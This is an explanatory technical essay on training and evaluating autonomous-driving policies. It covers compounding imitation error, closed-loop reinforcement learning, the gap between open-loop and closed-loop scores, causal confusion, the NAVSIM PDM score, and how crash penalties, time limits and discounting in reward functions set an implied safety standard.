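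Small copying errors can grow exponentially even in a system where the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. This can happen when the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its actions change gradually with the state. For any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic, there is a system in which the error during use grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. Dividing the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can grow in the same way.

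The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. Reversing with and without a trailer is a rough analogy. To swing the back of a car to the left, a driver turns the wheel left, but to swing a trailer to the left, the driver first has to turn the wheel right. A front-camera recording of someone reversing perfectly straight doesn't show whether there is a trailer, so it doesn't show which correction to copy.

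In the mathematical version, the state has two coordinates. Near the resting point, the demonstrations contain no deviation in the first coordinate. Suppose the imitator responds to a deviation $x$ there with an action $ax$. For one choice of constants, each step multiplies the deviation by

$$
1.25 + a \ \text{ in one system and } \ a - 0.9375 \ \text{ in the other.}
$$

A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. One system therefore needs $a$ below −0.25 and the other needs $a$ above −0.0625, so no value satisfies both. The best compromise is about −0.16, and the deviation still grows by about 9% a step. Each system's own expert removes the deviation in one step, with $a = -1.25$ for the first system and $a = 0.9375$ for the second.

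Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle if left alone, but it wouldn't copy the expert's actions in the second coordinate. Copying those actions cancels a link between the coordinates that had kept one of the systems stable. The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's behaviour is too complicated to learn perfectly from a limited number of demonstrations.

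Simchowitz and colleagues then trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations from a four-dimensional version and ran them for up to 32 steps. With squared-error cloning, the policies' errors when run grew while their loss on held-out demonstrations was still falling. A diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it carried out actions in *chunks* of four or eight without checking the state within a chunk. With chunks, the error did not grow exponentially, which the researchers attribute to the system's own stability while each chunk runs. Random actions beat every trained policy because they don't react to deviations and so can't amplify them.

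Random steering would be dangerous in a car, which is a reason not to apply this experiment directly to roads. A car doesn't return to its lane by itself. If it points one degree off course at 30 m/s with its wheels straight, it moves sideways by about half a metre every second until someone steers. Carrying out actions in chunks also delays reactions. A chunk of eight actions at ten a second lasts 0.8 seconds, and in that time a car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres without responding to anything new.

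The exponential result applies to imitators that are smooth, respond only to the current state, and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. The construction can fail if any one of these properties is missing. A policy with memory can use the system's response to its first action to determine which correction it needs. Even a policy that alternates between the two corrections soon applies the right one. A diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state, so the main result does not cover it, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound for many policies of this kind.

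Better demonstrations can also help. If the expert visits a wide enough range of states, for example because someone added noise to its actions, the recordings include corrections, and plain behaviour cloning keeps errors from growing exponentially. But for systems that are unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases in which no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can prevent this growth.

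### Rewarding the car for staying near the expert

A simulator lets a policy experience its own mistakes, but the human driver is no longer there to label them. *DriveMLP* uses the recorded path as a substitute. At each step the planner receives the reward

$$
r = 0.7\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\Big) + 0.3\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\Delta v|}{4}\Big),
$$

where $\delta$ is its distance from the expert's position at the same moment, $\kappa$ is the distance the expert moved in that step, and $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\kappa$ so that a stationary expert doesn't cause a division by zero.) If $\delta$ equals $\kappa$, the exponential for position is about 0.72, and at three times that distance it is 0.37. Driving exactly like the human still earns the most. But the reward also applies after the car has drifted, and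 reinforcement learning can discover that steering back pays.

Dividing by $\kappa$ makes the reward tolerate larger position errors at high speed, where the same steering error moves the car further. This makes training easier, but it doesn't make a one-metre position error on a motorway any less dangerous.

The simulated drive ends, with a penalty of 1, if the car leaves the drivable area, overlaps another road user or an obstacle, or goes more than twice as fast as the expert (when the expert is moving faster than 1 m/s). The other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so these rules keep the car near the recorded situation. Removing any one of them lowered the planner's score on the reactive version of a standard nuPlan test, from 86.51 out of 100 with all the rules to 78.67 without the off-road rule, 79.14 without the collision rule and 84.11 without the speed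 rule. Because the training penalises crashes directly, the objective is not purely imitation.

The same network scored only 32.36 on that test when it learned by behaviour cloning. Size didn't explain the difference, because a network with 112,000 parameters scored 82.22 after closed-loop training, while one with 8.7 million scored about 32 after cloning. But the 54-point gap exaggerates the benefit of closed-loop training, because the cloned network was a weak baseline. Flow Planner, a much more elaborate planner trained on recordings, scored 83.31. When *DriveMLP* applied its training to networks adapted from three existing planners, they scored between 1 and 5 points higher than the originals.

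Closed-loop training had a clearer advantage when the researchers added noise to the controls. In the reactive test, *DriveMLP* still scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40, even though half of its training samples used artificially disturbed recordings, a technique that goes back to the ChauffeurNet planner. *DriveMLP*, the simpler planner, did worse than Flow Planner in the non-reactive version of another nuPlan test, scoring 86.38 to Flow Planner's 89.88. *DriveMLP*'s remaining failures included overshooting turns and braking late.

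### A teacher that can label any state

A recorded human path is a good guide only while the policy stays close to it. If the human drove past a parked van but the policy stopped behind it, the human's recorded position is soon far ahead, and the distance to that position is of little use for working out how to get round the van. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervision from human recordings becomes more biased as the policy moves away from them. DAgger avoids this problem but needs an expert that can label huge numbers of states, so *OPTED* trains one.

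The expert, or teacher, learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator that draws no images. The teacher receives the map and the exact positions of other road users, so each step takes little compute. The student is a camera-based policy that has already learned from demonstrations. It drives in AlpaSim, a simulator that draws images, and the program copies each state the student reaches into the teacher's simulator. The teacher drives on from there for a few seconds, and the student trains to plan the same path. Unlike the original DAgger, this method keeps only recent drives in the training data.

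Da Col and colleagues tested two students, LTFv6 and VaVAM, on 441 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path. Otherwise, it gets full marks if the car covers at least 80% of the recorded route, and proportionally less if the car covers less. They compared OPTED with further behaviour cloning on the same training scenes and with a method that guides a drifting car back to the human's path.

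| Training | LTFv6: score | LTFv6: scenes with at-fault collision | VaVAM: score | VaVAM: scenes with at-fault collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Released model | 26.5% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 18.6% |
| Further behaviour cloning | 12.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 12.8% |
| Guidance back to the human path | 32.9% | 17.1% | 30.7% | 11.0% |
| OPTED | 41.8% | 23.4% | 37.1% | 13.5% |

OPTED had the best score for both students, but LTFv6 caused collisions in more than twice as many scenes as before. Da Col and colleagues explain that it also drove further before failing, so the distance between collisions was about the same. That is fair, but it means the gain came from staying on the road and making progress. Guidance back to the human path led to fewer at-fault collisions for both students. For LTFv6, it also nearly matched OPTED in distance per infraction (collisions and departures from the road), at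 0.42 kilometres against 0.43.

The strongest argument for the method is how little simulated driving the student needs. In a separate test without cameras, the student reached 95% of its teacher's score after 6,800 simulated drives, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. The teacher had trained on 22 million drives, but a camera-based student doesn't have to repeat them in the compute-heavy simulator.

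The teacher that drove best did not produce the best student. In the test without cameras, a teacher with memory drove 3.74 kilometres per infraction, and its student drove 2.08. Da Col and colleagues chose a teacher without memory, which drove only 3.17 kilometres per infraction, but its student drove 2.86. They suggest that a teacher with memory makes decisions that depend on earlier events, which a student looking only at the current scene can't reproduce. The teacher also has to label each state from that state alone, because it wasn't driving when the student got there.

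OPTED can label states that no human visited, but it still depends on a hand-written reward. The reward gave the teacher points for making progress in the right lane and reaching places along the route, and penalized it for collisions and leaving the road.

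## Why can a model predict human driving well and still drive badly?

Simulated driving takes a lot of computing, so many teams first measure a model's imitation loss on human recordings kept out of training. A low loss means that the model can predict what drivers do in scenes it hasn't trained on. But this loss is a proxy for good driving, and researchers have checked how good a proxy it is by testing the same models on such recordings and in simulation.

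### Equal errors, different drivers

The most direct check is *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). Researchers trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), network depth, the loss and other settings. The simulator's expert handled throttle and brake, so only steering could differ. The researchers measured each network's squared steering error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 drives in a town and weather that were new to it.

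Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between error and the share of drives completed was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Two networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 drives and the other completed 14. The researchers also tested using the error to choose the best of a few networks that differ in one setting. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, while choosing at random would have been right in about four.

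Averaging a model's prediction errors ignores their order. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s with its front wheels always half a degree off. If the error switches sides every tenth of a second, the car is about 6 centimetres out of place after four seconds. If the error is always to the left, the car is off by 2.5 metres, yet the squared error is identical. Averaging also hides rare mistakes. The researchers examined a network that crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its predictions looked much like those of a network that completed most of its drives, apart from a large, brief error in a turn.

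Better recordings made the loss more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included noise in the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from two side cameras, because these data show the road as it looks from a car that has drifted. Changing the loss formula helped less, with a correlation of 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for scoring only the network's choice of left, right or straight.

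Surprisingly, weighting errors by speed didn't improve on absolute error, even though the same steering error moves a fast car further. A likely reason is that the expert drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down for turns, so the weighting gave less importance to errors in turns, where the failing network crashed.

### Better predictions and worse driving

Improving the predictions can make the driving worse. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, whose 15-second scenes come from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's path. The closed-loop scores measure collisions, progress, comfort and similar outcomes. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

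| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with learned later waypoints) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

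PDM-Open predicted the human's path best, although its only inputs were the centerline of its route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. PDM-Closed improves on IDM by simulating it with 15 combinations of five target speeds and three positions in the lane, then choosing the one with the best rule-based score.

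To build PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues kept the first two seconds of each PDM-Closed plan, which are all the nuPlan controller uses, and had a network adjust the later waypoints to resemble a human's. The car drove exactly as before, but its open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. When the network could also adjust the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

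The simulator probably inflates the scores of the rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, also found that learned planners did well in open loop and struggled in closed loop. But it warns that the reactive traffic also follows a version of IDM, which may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. Dauner and colleagues add that this traffic is unrealistically passive, while replayed traffic is too aggressive. The human's recorded path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, probably in part because it can't adjust when other vehicles behave differently from the recording. A planner that scores 92 there therefore doesn't necessarily drive better than a person.

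Learned planners no longer trail on nuPlan. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports an average closed-loop score of 93.57 across three nuPlan test sets, and its planner scored higher than the replayed human path on each. The planner was trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop and also searched over possible actions while driving, so the result doesn't show that the open-loop score is a good guide to driving.

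### Predicting a path without looking at the road

A planner can get a good open-loop score with very little information. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested planners on nuScenes, another collection of real driving. Their Ego-MLP network received the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a driving command, but no camera images. Its predicted positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. UniAD and VAD, two elaborate camera-based models that also received the car's motion, had average errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres. Ego-MLP's predicted paths also hit other objects about as rarely as theirs did.

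This works because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the best guess is usually that the car will continue its current motion. VAD seems to have learned to rely on the car's current motion too. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, it planned wildly impractical paths.

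When Li and colleagues counted collisions with the edge of the road, Ego-MLP, the network without cameras, did worse than UniAD, with a rate of 6.6% at three seconds compared with 3.2%. The difference had not shown up in the distance from the human's path, because a car can be very close to that path and still be over the kerb.

Open-loop tests have the advantage of using images and traffic from actual roads. Li and colleagues point out that simulated images and drivers are never fully realistic. Many developers therefore use both kinds of test, as NVIDIA does for Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model released in August 2026 as the successor to Alpamayo-R1. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the model's path error over 6.4 seconds was 0.911 metres.

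That figure is a *minADE₆*. ADE is average displacement error, the average distance between matching points on the planned and recorded paths. The model proposes six paths, and only the one closest to the human's counts. A car has to drive one path without knowing which the human would have chosen, so its error can be much larger than that figure.

The recorded traffic also can't respond to the plan. Closed-loop tests on 913 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop measures had missed, according to a summary that NVIDIA labels as AI-generated. According to NVIDIA's guide to closed-loop training, models that combine vision, language and action still train mostly in open loop.

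### Learning an effect as if it were a cause

Compounding error explains some of these failures, but a model can also fail before it drifts. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that turns on a tenth of a second after the driver presses the brake and turns off a tenth of a second after the driver releases it. In a one-minute recording with ten images a second, the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600 images, the one where braking begins and the one just after it ends, so it is 99.7% accurate.

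A car that brakes only when its brake light is on will never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on. The policy has mistaken an effect of the expert's action for its cause, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified as a fundamental problem in learning from demonstrations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well in all of them.

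A model can make the same mistake without a dashboard light. Drivers rarely change their action from one tenth of a second to the next, so their previous action predicts their next one very well. If the model receives several recent images, it can infer the previous action and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common form of causal confusion. A policy that does this tends to keep its speed when the car ahead slows down, and so brakes too late.

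The nuPlan experiments contain a likely example. Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open the car's current motion, then added its motion over the previous two seconds. The open-loop score, which measures how well the network predicts a human driver, rose from 69 to 72, but the reactive closed-loop score, which measures how well it drives, fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, which drove best among the learned planners, received no information about the car's speed or acceleration.

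Removing inputs is a crude solution because a driver needs to know the car's speed. In the 2019 work on causal confusion, researchers instead trained a policy that could use many combinations of inputs, then let it act to find out which combination worked. The number of combinations doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. The researchers validated the method only in simplified settings. Pfrommer and colleagues identify misleading inputs by changing the starting conditions of demonstrations. They tested this on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm, both far easier than driving in traffic.

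### When the expert knows more than the learner

Sometimes the learner's data doesn't include the cause of the expert's action. In a simulator, an expert program can read the exact position of every road user, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. When the expert brakes for the pedestrian, the learner's images show only the van. Other recordings show similar vans and no braking, so the learner has no sound way to predict when to brake and may learn to rely on something irrelevant.

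Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) call this visibility asymmetry in *LEAD*. They also describe uncertainty asymmetry, where the expert knows other vehicles' speeds exactly and can turn safely through a narrow gap. A learner that copies the turn with only a rough estimate of those speeds may cause a crash.

Researchers changed a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator so that it relied less on information unavailable to the learner. The new expert ignored road users outside the learner's camera view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, braked for visible hazards nearby even if their predicted paths didn't cross its own, and left larger margins when turning across oncoming traffic. The researchers then trained the same network separately on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route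 completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction.

On routes of about 2 kilometres, the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. Both experts scored 73, so the new one was a better teacher but not a better driver. On routes of about 150 metres, the learner's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Short routes give a car less time to meet a situation it can't handle.

This remedy is hard to apply to human demonstrations, because nobody can edit what a person noticed. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether similar changes would help there. A gap also remained in simulation, even after they improved the network, gave it more sensors and trained it on more data. Their best learner scored 62 on the longer routes. In a town missing from its training data, its distance-adjusted score was 4.0, while the old expert scored 58.5.

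### Steering straight for the target

In that experiment, the expert also had the complete route, while the learner received only one target point at a time and learned to steer straight for it, even when an obstacle was in the way. Researchers call this *target-point bias*. It produces low losses on recordings because human and simulated experts usually drive towards the next point on their route.

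Nguyen and colleagues first removed a small part of the network that added the target just before the final plan, and instead supplied the target earlier, with the information about the scene. This raised the driving score on the longer routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next targets together raised it to 42.1. But weakening the bias toward the target also made the car leave its route more often, because aiming at the target had pulled the car back when it drifted.

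KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), published in November, treats target points and the car's own speed as two shortcuts that a network will take if it can. KE:SAI is a research group that shares several members with the LEAD team. Its recipe withholds each shortcut until the network has learned to do without it:

1. The network learns to recognise the road and other road users from images.
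2. It learns to plan, with the car's speed as an input but no target points.
3. It learns to follow target points, while the part that interprets images stays fixed.

Even in the last stage, training removes each of the three target points with a probability of 91%. All three are missing from about 75% of the samples (0.91 cubed), so the network still has to work out most plans from the road itself. The planner learns by flow matching because a regression loss would average the branches of a fork when the target points are missing. It also receives an image from one second earlier, because a single image contains no motion and would leave the planner more dependent on its own speed. However, past images can encourage copying, as in the copycat problem.

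KE:SAI released a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures. One alternative, giving the planner target points from the start, worked less well for the same amount of computing. Nguyen and colleagues report that some earlier researchers had limited success when they added more route information without changing how the network used it.

The finished policy has 68 million parameters and trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day on eight processors. According to KE:SAI, it drove better in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although Alpamayo 1 had trained on 80,000 hours. With one set of parameters, it also roughly matched the best published policies on six benchmarks, counting only policies that imitate humans, without closed-loop training or benchmark-specific adjustments. These results are good evidence that shortcuts had been limiting how well imitation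 worked, but they don't show how much closed-loop training would add.

### Scoring the plan by its consequences

A test can also stop measuring a plan's distance from the human driver's path, because that measure can favour an unsafe plan over a safe one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the recorded driver travels at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at a safe 70 km/h has an average displacement error of 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps the driver's speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres, about one-twentieth as large.

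NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses nuPlan data, was an attempt to correct this. It simulates each plan for four seconds and gives it a *PDM score*, named after the Predictive Driver Model planners in the table above. In the first version of NAVSIM, the formula is

$$
\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.
$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it hits another road user through its own fault. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays within the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. $EP$ compares the car's progress with what the PDM-Closed planner achieves with perfect information about the scene. $TTC$ measures whether the car avoids coming within a short time of a collision, assuming everyone keeps the same speed and direction. $C$ measures comfort.

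The safety terms multiply everything else, so no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a crash in the same scene. In a simplified version of the score, the 70 km/h plan in KE:SAI's example gets 0.70 and the swerve gets 0. A network that receives only the car's own motion now does badly too. Kirby and colleagues list its score as 65.6 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers.

Human drivers scored 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Putting these into the formula gives 94.8, so they lost nearly all of the other 5.2 points by driving less far than a rule-based planner would have.

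The ban on trading safety for progress also applies only within a scene, because the benchmark averages its scores across scenes. One crash in a hundred scenes lowers the average by about one point, and 2.4 points of extra progress in every scene would offset that. The best planner from Kirby and colleagues scored 94.6 overall, almost level with humans, with 99.1 for collisions, 99.2 for staying on the road and 91.6 for progress. Its extra progress added about 1.7 points, which offset most of what it lost through collisions and leaving the road.

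The score doesn't penalise some dangerous driving. A car that overtakes a cyclist on a parallel path, ten centimetres away, can get full marks for $NC$ and $TTC$ because it doesn't hit the cyclist and wouldn't if both continued straight ahead. These omissions matter more when designers use the score as a training target, because a policy can then learn to exploit them.

The simulation also lasts only four seconds, during which the car follows its original plan without replanning and other road users move as they did in the recording. NAVSIM's second version tests recovery by preparing images from slightly different positions, headings and speeds, and giving more weight to those closest to where the plan would have taken the car. One model from Nguyen and colleagues scored 86.4 on the first version and 31.4 on a difficult test set from the second. A planner with privileged information scored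 only 51.3 on that set, so harder scenes and additional rules must account for some of the drop.

Tests with these prepared images still don't show the consequences of a series of decisions, whereas AlpaSim does because it produces new images after every action. For a public challenge in 2026, KE:SAI and its partners also limited each policy to 16 GiB of graphics memory and set a target of ten plans a second, because some planners with high NAVSIM scores needed too much memory or ran too slowly for a real car.

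## How is a reward for good driving written?

The PDM score combines collisions, progress and comfort in one formula. Anyone who writes such a formula, or a reward for training, has to choose which factors to include and how much each one counts.

### Listing and measuring the outcomes

Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. How much each should count depends on whose interests the designer considers and may differ between cities.

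Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking why each item on such a list matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so a single entry for time replaces them. Each remaining objective then needs a measurable stand-in. Seconds work well for time, but for collisions they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). An emergency stop that saves a cyclist also has a high peak, so this stand-in would penalise some driving it should encourage. They advise using several stand-ins for an objective, so that a policy can't exploit all of them at once.

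Progress looks easy to measure. If $d_t$ is the length of route remaining at step $t$ and $d_0$ is the full length, the reward for each step can be

$$
\frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0},
$$

which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Now compare two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway, so it earns 0.5 per trip. The other cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest, so it also averages 0.5. The progress term rates them equal, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, and most passengers would probably agree.

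Rewarding only arrival would distinguish between the two services, but it would also treat a drop-off 50 metres from the door like a trip that never began. The value of a partial trip depends on information the car rarely has. A halfway drop-off is much worse for a passenger who urgently needs medicine than for one who wanted a snack.

Traffic law is difficult to include in the reward because breaking it can lead to a fine, time in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these to a common unit. The penalties also leave out the burden on other people, such as the police. If the designer adds that burden, the reward may count some harm twice, because the collision term may already include it. Someone also has to encode the traffic laws of every region where the car will drive.

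Passengers can have a bad trip even when nothing goes wrong. A driver who brakes late may stop safely, but the passenger has spent a moment wondering whether the driver has seen the queue ahead. Ratings after each trip would capture some of this, though people's reports of their own experience are biased and constant surveys are a nuisance. Knox and colleagues also consider observing whether passengers use the service again, but that information would arrive long after the braking it is meant to help evaluate.

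Most published rewards use simpler measures. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision, is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative is a penalty of $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. This gives 1,500 points at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

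Many rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can also earn reward by driving away from its destination. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore prefer to measure distance along the route. Nine of the papers they reviewed had no term for comfort, and the rewards consistently left out fuel and other running costs. Two papers penalised hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop.

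### Choosing the weights

The usual way to combine the measurements $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ is a weighted sum:

$$
r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots + w_n x_n .
$$

Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add their terms without weights, so the units of each term determine how much it counts. One reward from 2018 gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h at every step, ten times a second, and deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so the deduction cancels the points from a sixth of a second of driving.

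The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 did have weights. As Knox and colleagues describe it, a metre of progress added 1 point, while total collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points, as much as the car gained from a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. With both rewards, a collision also ended the drive, so the car lost any points it would have gained afterwards.

A sum lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another. That may be wrong when success requires several things at once, such as arriving and not crashing. The PDM score multiplies by its safety terms for this reason, and some designers rank rules by priority instead.

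Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding weights by expressing every outcome in money. The return would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. Some of these prices already exist. Government agencies price small reductions in the risk of death with a *value of statistical life*, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million for 2020.

If passing the cyclist on the 30 mph road saves the driver 30 seconds, and the driver values time at $20 an hour (an invented figure), the saving is worth about 17 cents. At $11.6 million per death, passing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a one-in-70-million chance of killing the cyclist. The 1,000-point penalty in the earlier example allowed nearly a one-in-six chance of a collision. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many collisions aren't fatal, but pricing the risk in money is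 clearly far stricter.

The designer would also need to put prices on injuries, fright and delays to other traffic, perhaps based on what people would pay to avoid them. Willingness to pay depends on income, so such a reward could protect people less in poor districts unless the designer used the same prices everywhere. Adding the amounts together also lets the driver's 17 cents offset a risk that falls entirely on the cyclist. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained on a reward of this kind.

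### How safe the reward requires the car to be

Whatever the units, the weights imply a standard of safety, which the designer can work out before training. Suppose the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a collision. A policy that crashes once every 100 km scores zero overall, the same as a parked car. Under this reward, a policy that crashes once every 101 km is better than not driving at all.

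More generally, if the car earns $g$ points per kilometre, loses $C$ points per crash and drives $D$ kilometres between crashes, driving matches parking when $gD - C = 0$, or

$$
D = \frac{C}{g}.
$$

If the reward gives one point per kilometre, the crash penalty equals the number of kilometres the car must drive per crash to break even. Regulators use similar figures. California collects miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is the safety driver taking over or the system switching off. Cautious safety drivers lower this figure while preventing collisions, so it should be read alongside miles per collision. Neither figure measures comfort, compliance with the law or anything else on the list.

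Knox and colleagues run the test on the same three drives that showed the flaw in the no-crash reward: success, a crash halfway and staying parked. They find the success rate $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$
G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .
$$

For a 10 km trip under the same reward, success earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking have equal expected reward when the probability of success is $p \approx 0.905$, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Including the half trip before the crash, that is 100 km per crash, as before. This version also works when parking doesn't score zero. If the designer deducts 5 points for a trip that never starts, the break-even distance falls from 100 km per crash to 65 km.

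Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine rewards from papers published between 2017 and 2020. Seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. The CARLA reward, for example, gave 501 points for the crash and 0 for parking. The other two gave a higher return for driving than for parking to any policy that drove more than a certain distance per crash, which was 1.02 km for one reward and 0.11 km for the other.

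None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated that such a driver crashes about once every 2,000 km, which is 2,000 times less often than even the strictest of these rewards would allow. They assumed that a drunk driver is 37 times as likely to crash as a sober one. A reward that gives one point per kilometre would therefore need a crash penalty of about 2,000 points to require the drunk teenager's standard and about 75,000 to require the sober teenager's.

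These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues often had to assume the length of the route, though they expect that other assumptions wouldn't change the overall result. One of the seven rewards was also for a racing video game, where road safety doesn't apply.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A policy crashes constantly when it first starts learning, so under a realistic penalty it earns the most reward by standing still, and it may never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues recommend starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to a realistic level as the driving improves.

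### How endings and discounting change the objective

The score for staying parked often depends on a time limit. The strictest of the nine rewards deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car would stay parked for the full 120 seconds, for a return of −120. If the limit were 60 seconds, the car would lose only 60 points, and the same calculation would give a required distance of 3.2 km per crash instead of 1.02, with no change to the reward formula.

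Whether a collision ends the drive also matters. If the car is earning points, it loses all those it would have earned later. *DriveMLP*'s 2026 reward gives up to 1 point per step and deducts 1 for a collision, so most of the deterrent comes from losing the points from the rest of the drive. Ending the drive can also help a car that is losing points, because it prevents further losses. Another of the nine rewards deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which ended the drive. Under that reward, a car that waits more than 10 seconds behind an obstacle that never moves loses more points than it would by driving into the obstacle.

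Discounting changes the objective as well. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times its full value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward 6.9 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. If the car decides only every 0.4 seconds, the same $\gamma$ halves a reward 27.6 seconds away.

The 2018 reward based on speed used $\gamma = 0.9$ with ten steps a second, so a 100-point penalty five seconds away counts as about half a point now. One extra point now would therefore outweigh a certain collision five seconds later, if we ignore the reward the car would have received after the crash.

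Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning and leave it out of their tests. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) instead includes the discount in its definition of what the designer wants. The second view describes training better, because a policy that maximises the discounted return will favour earlier rewards over later ones, whatever the designer intended.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

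A reward is *sparse* if it is nonzero only at rare events, such as a collision or the end of a trip, and *dense* if it gives feedback at almost every step. Sparse rewards can describe outcomes cleanly, but they are harder to learn from. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers that used CARLA and listed sparse rewards as an open problem.

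Sowerby and Zhou (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested rewards in environments small enough to list every state. Penalising each step led to faster learning than rewarding arrival at the goal, but dense rewards, which are given in every state, helped only when carefully designed.

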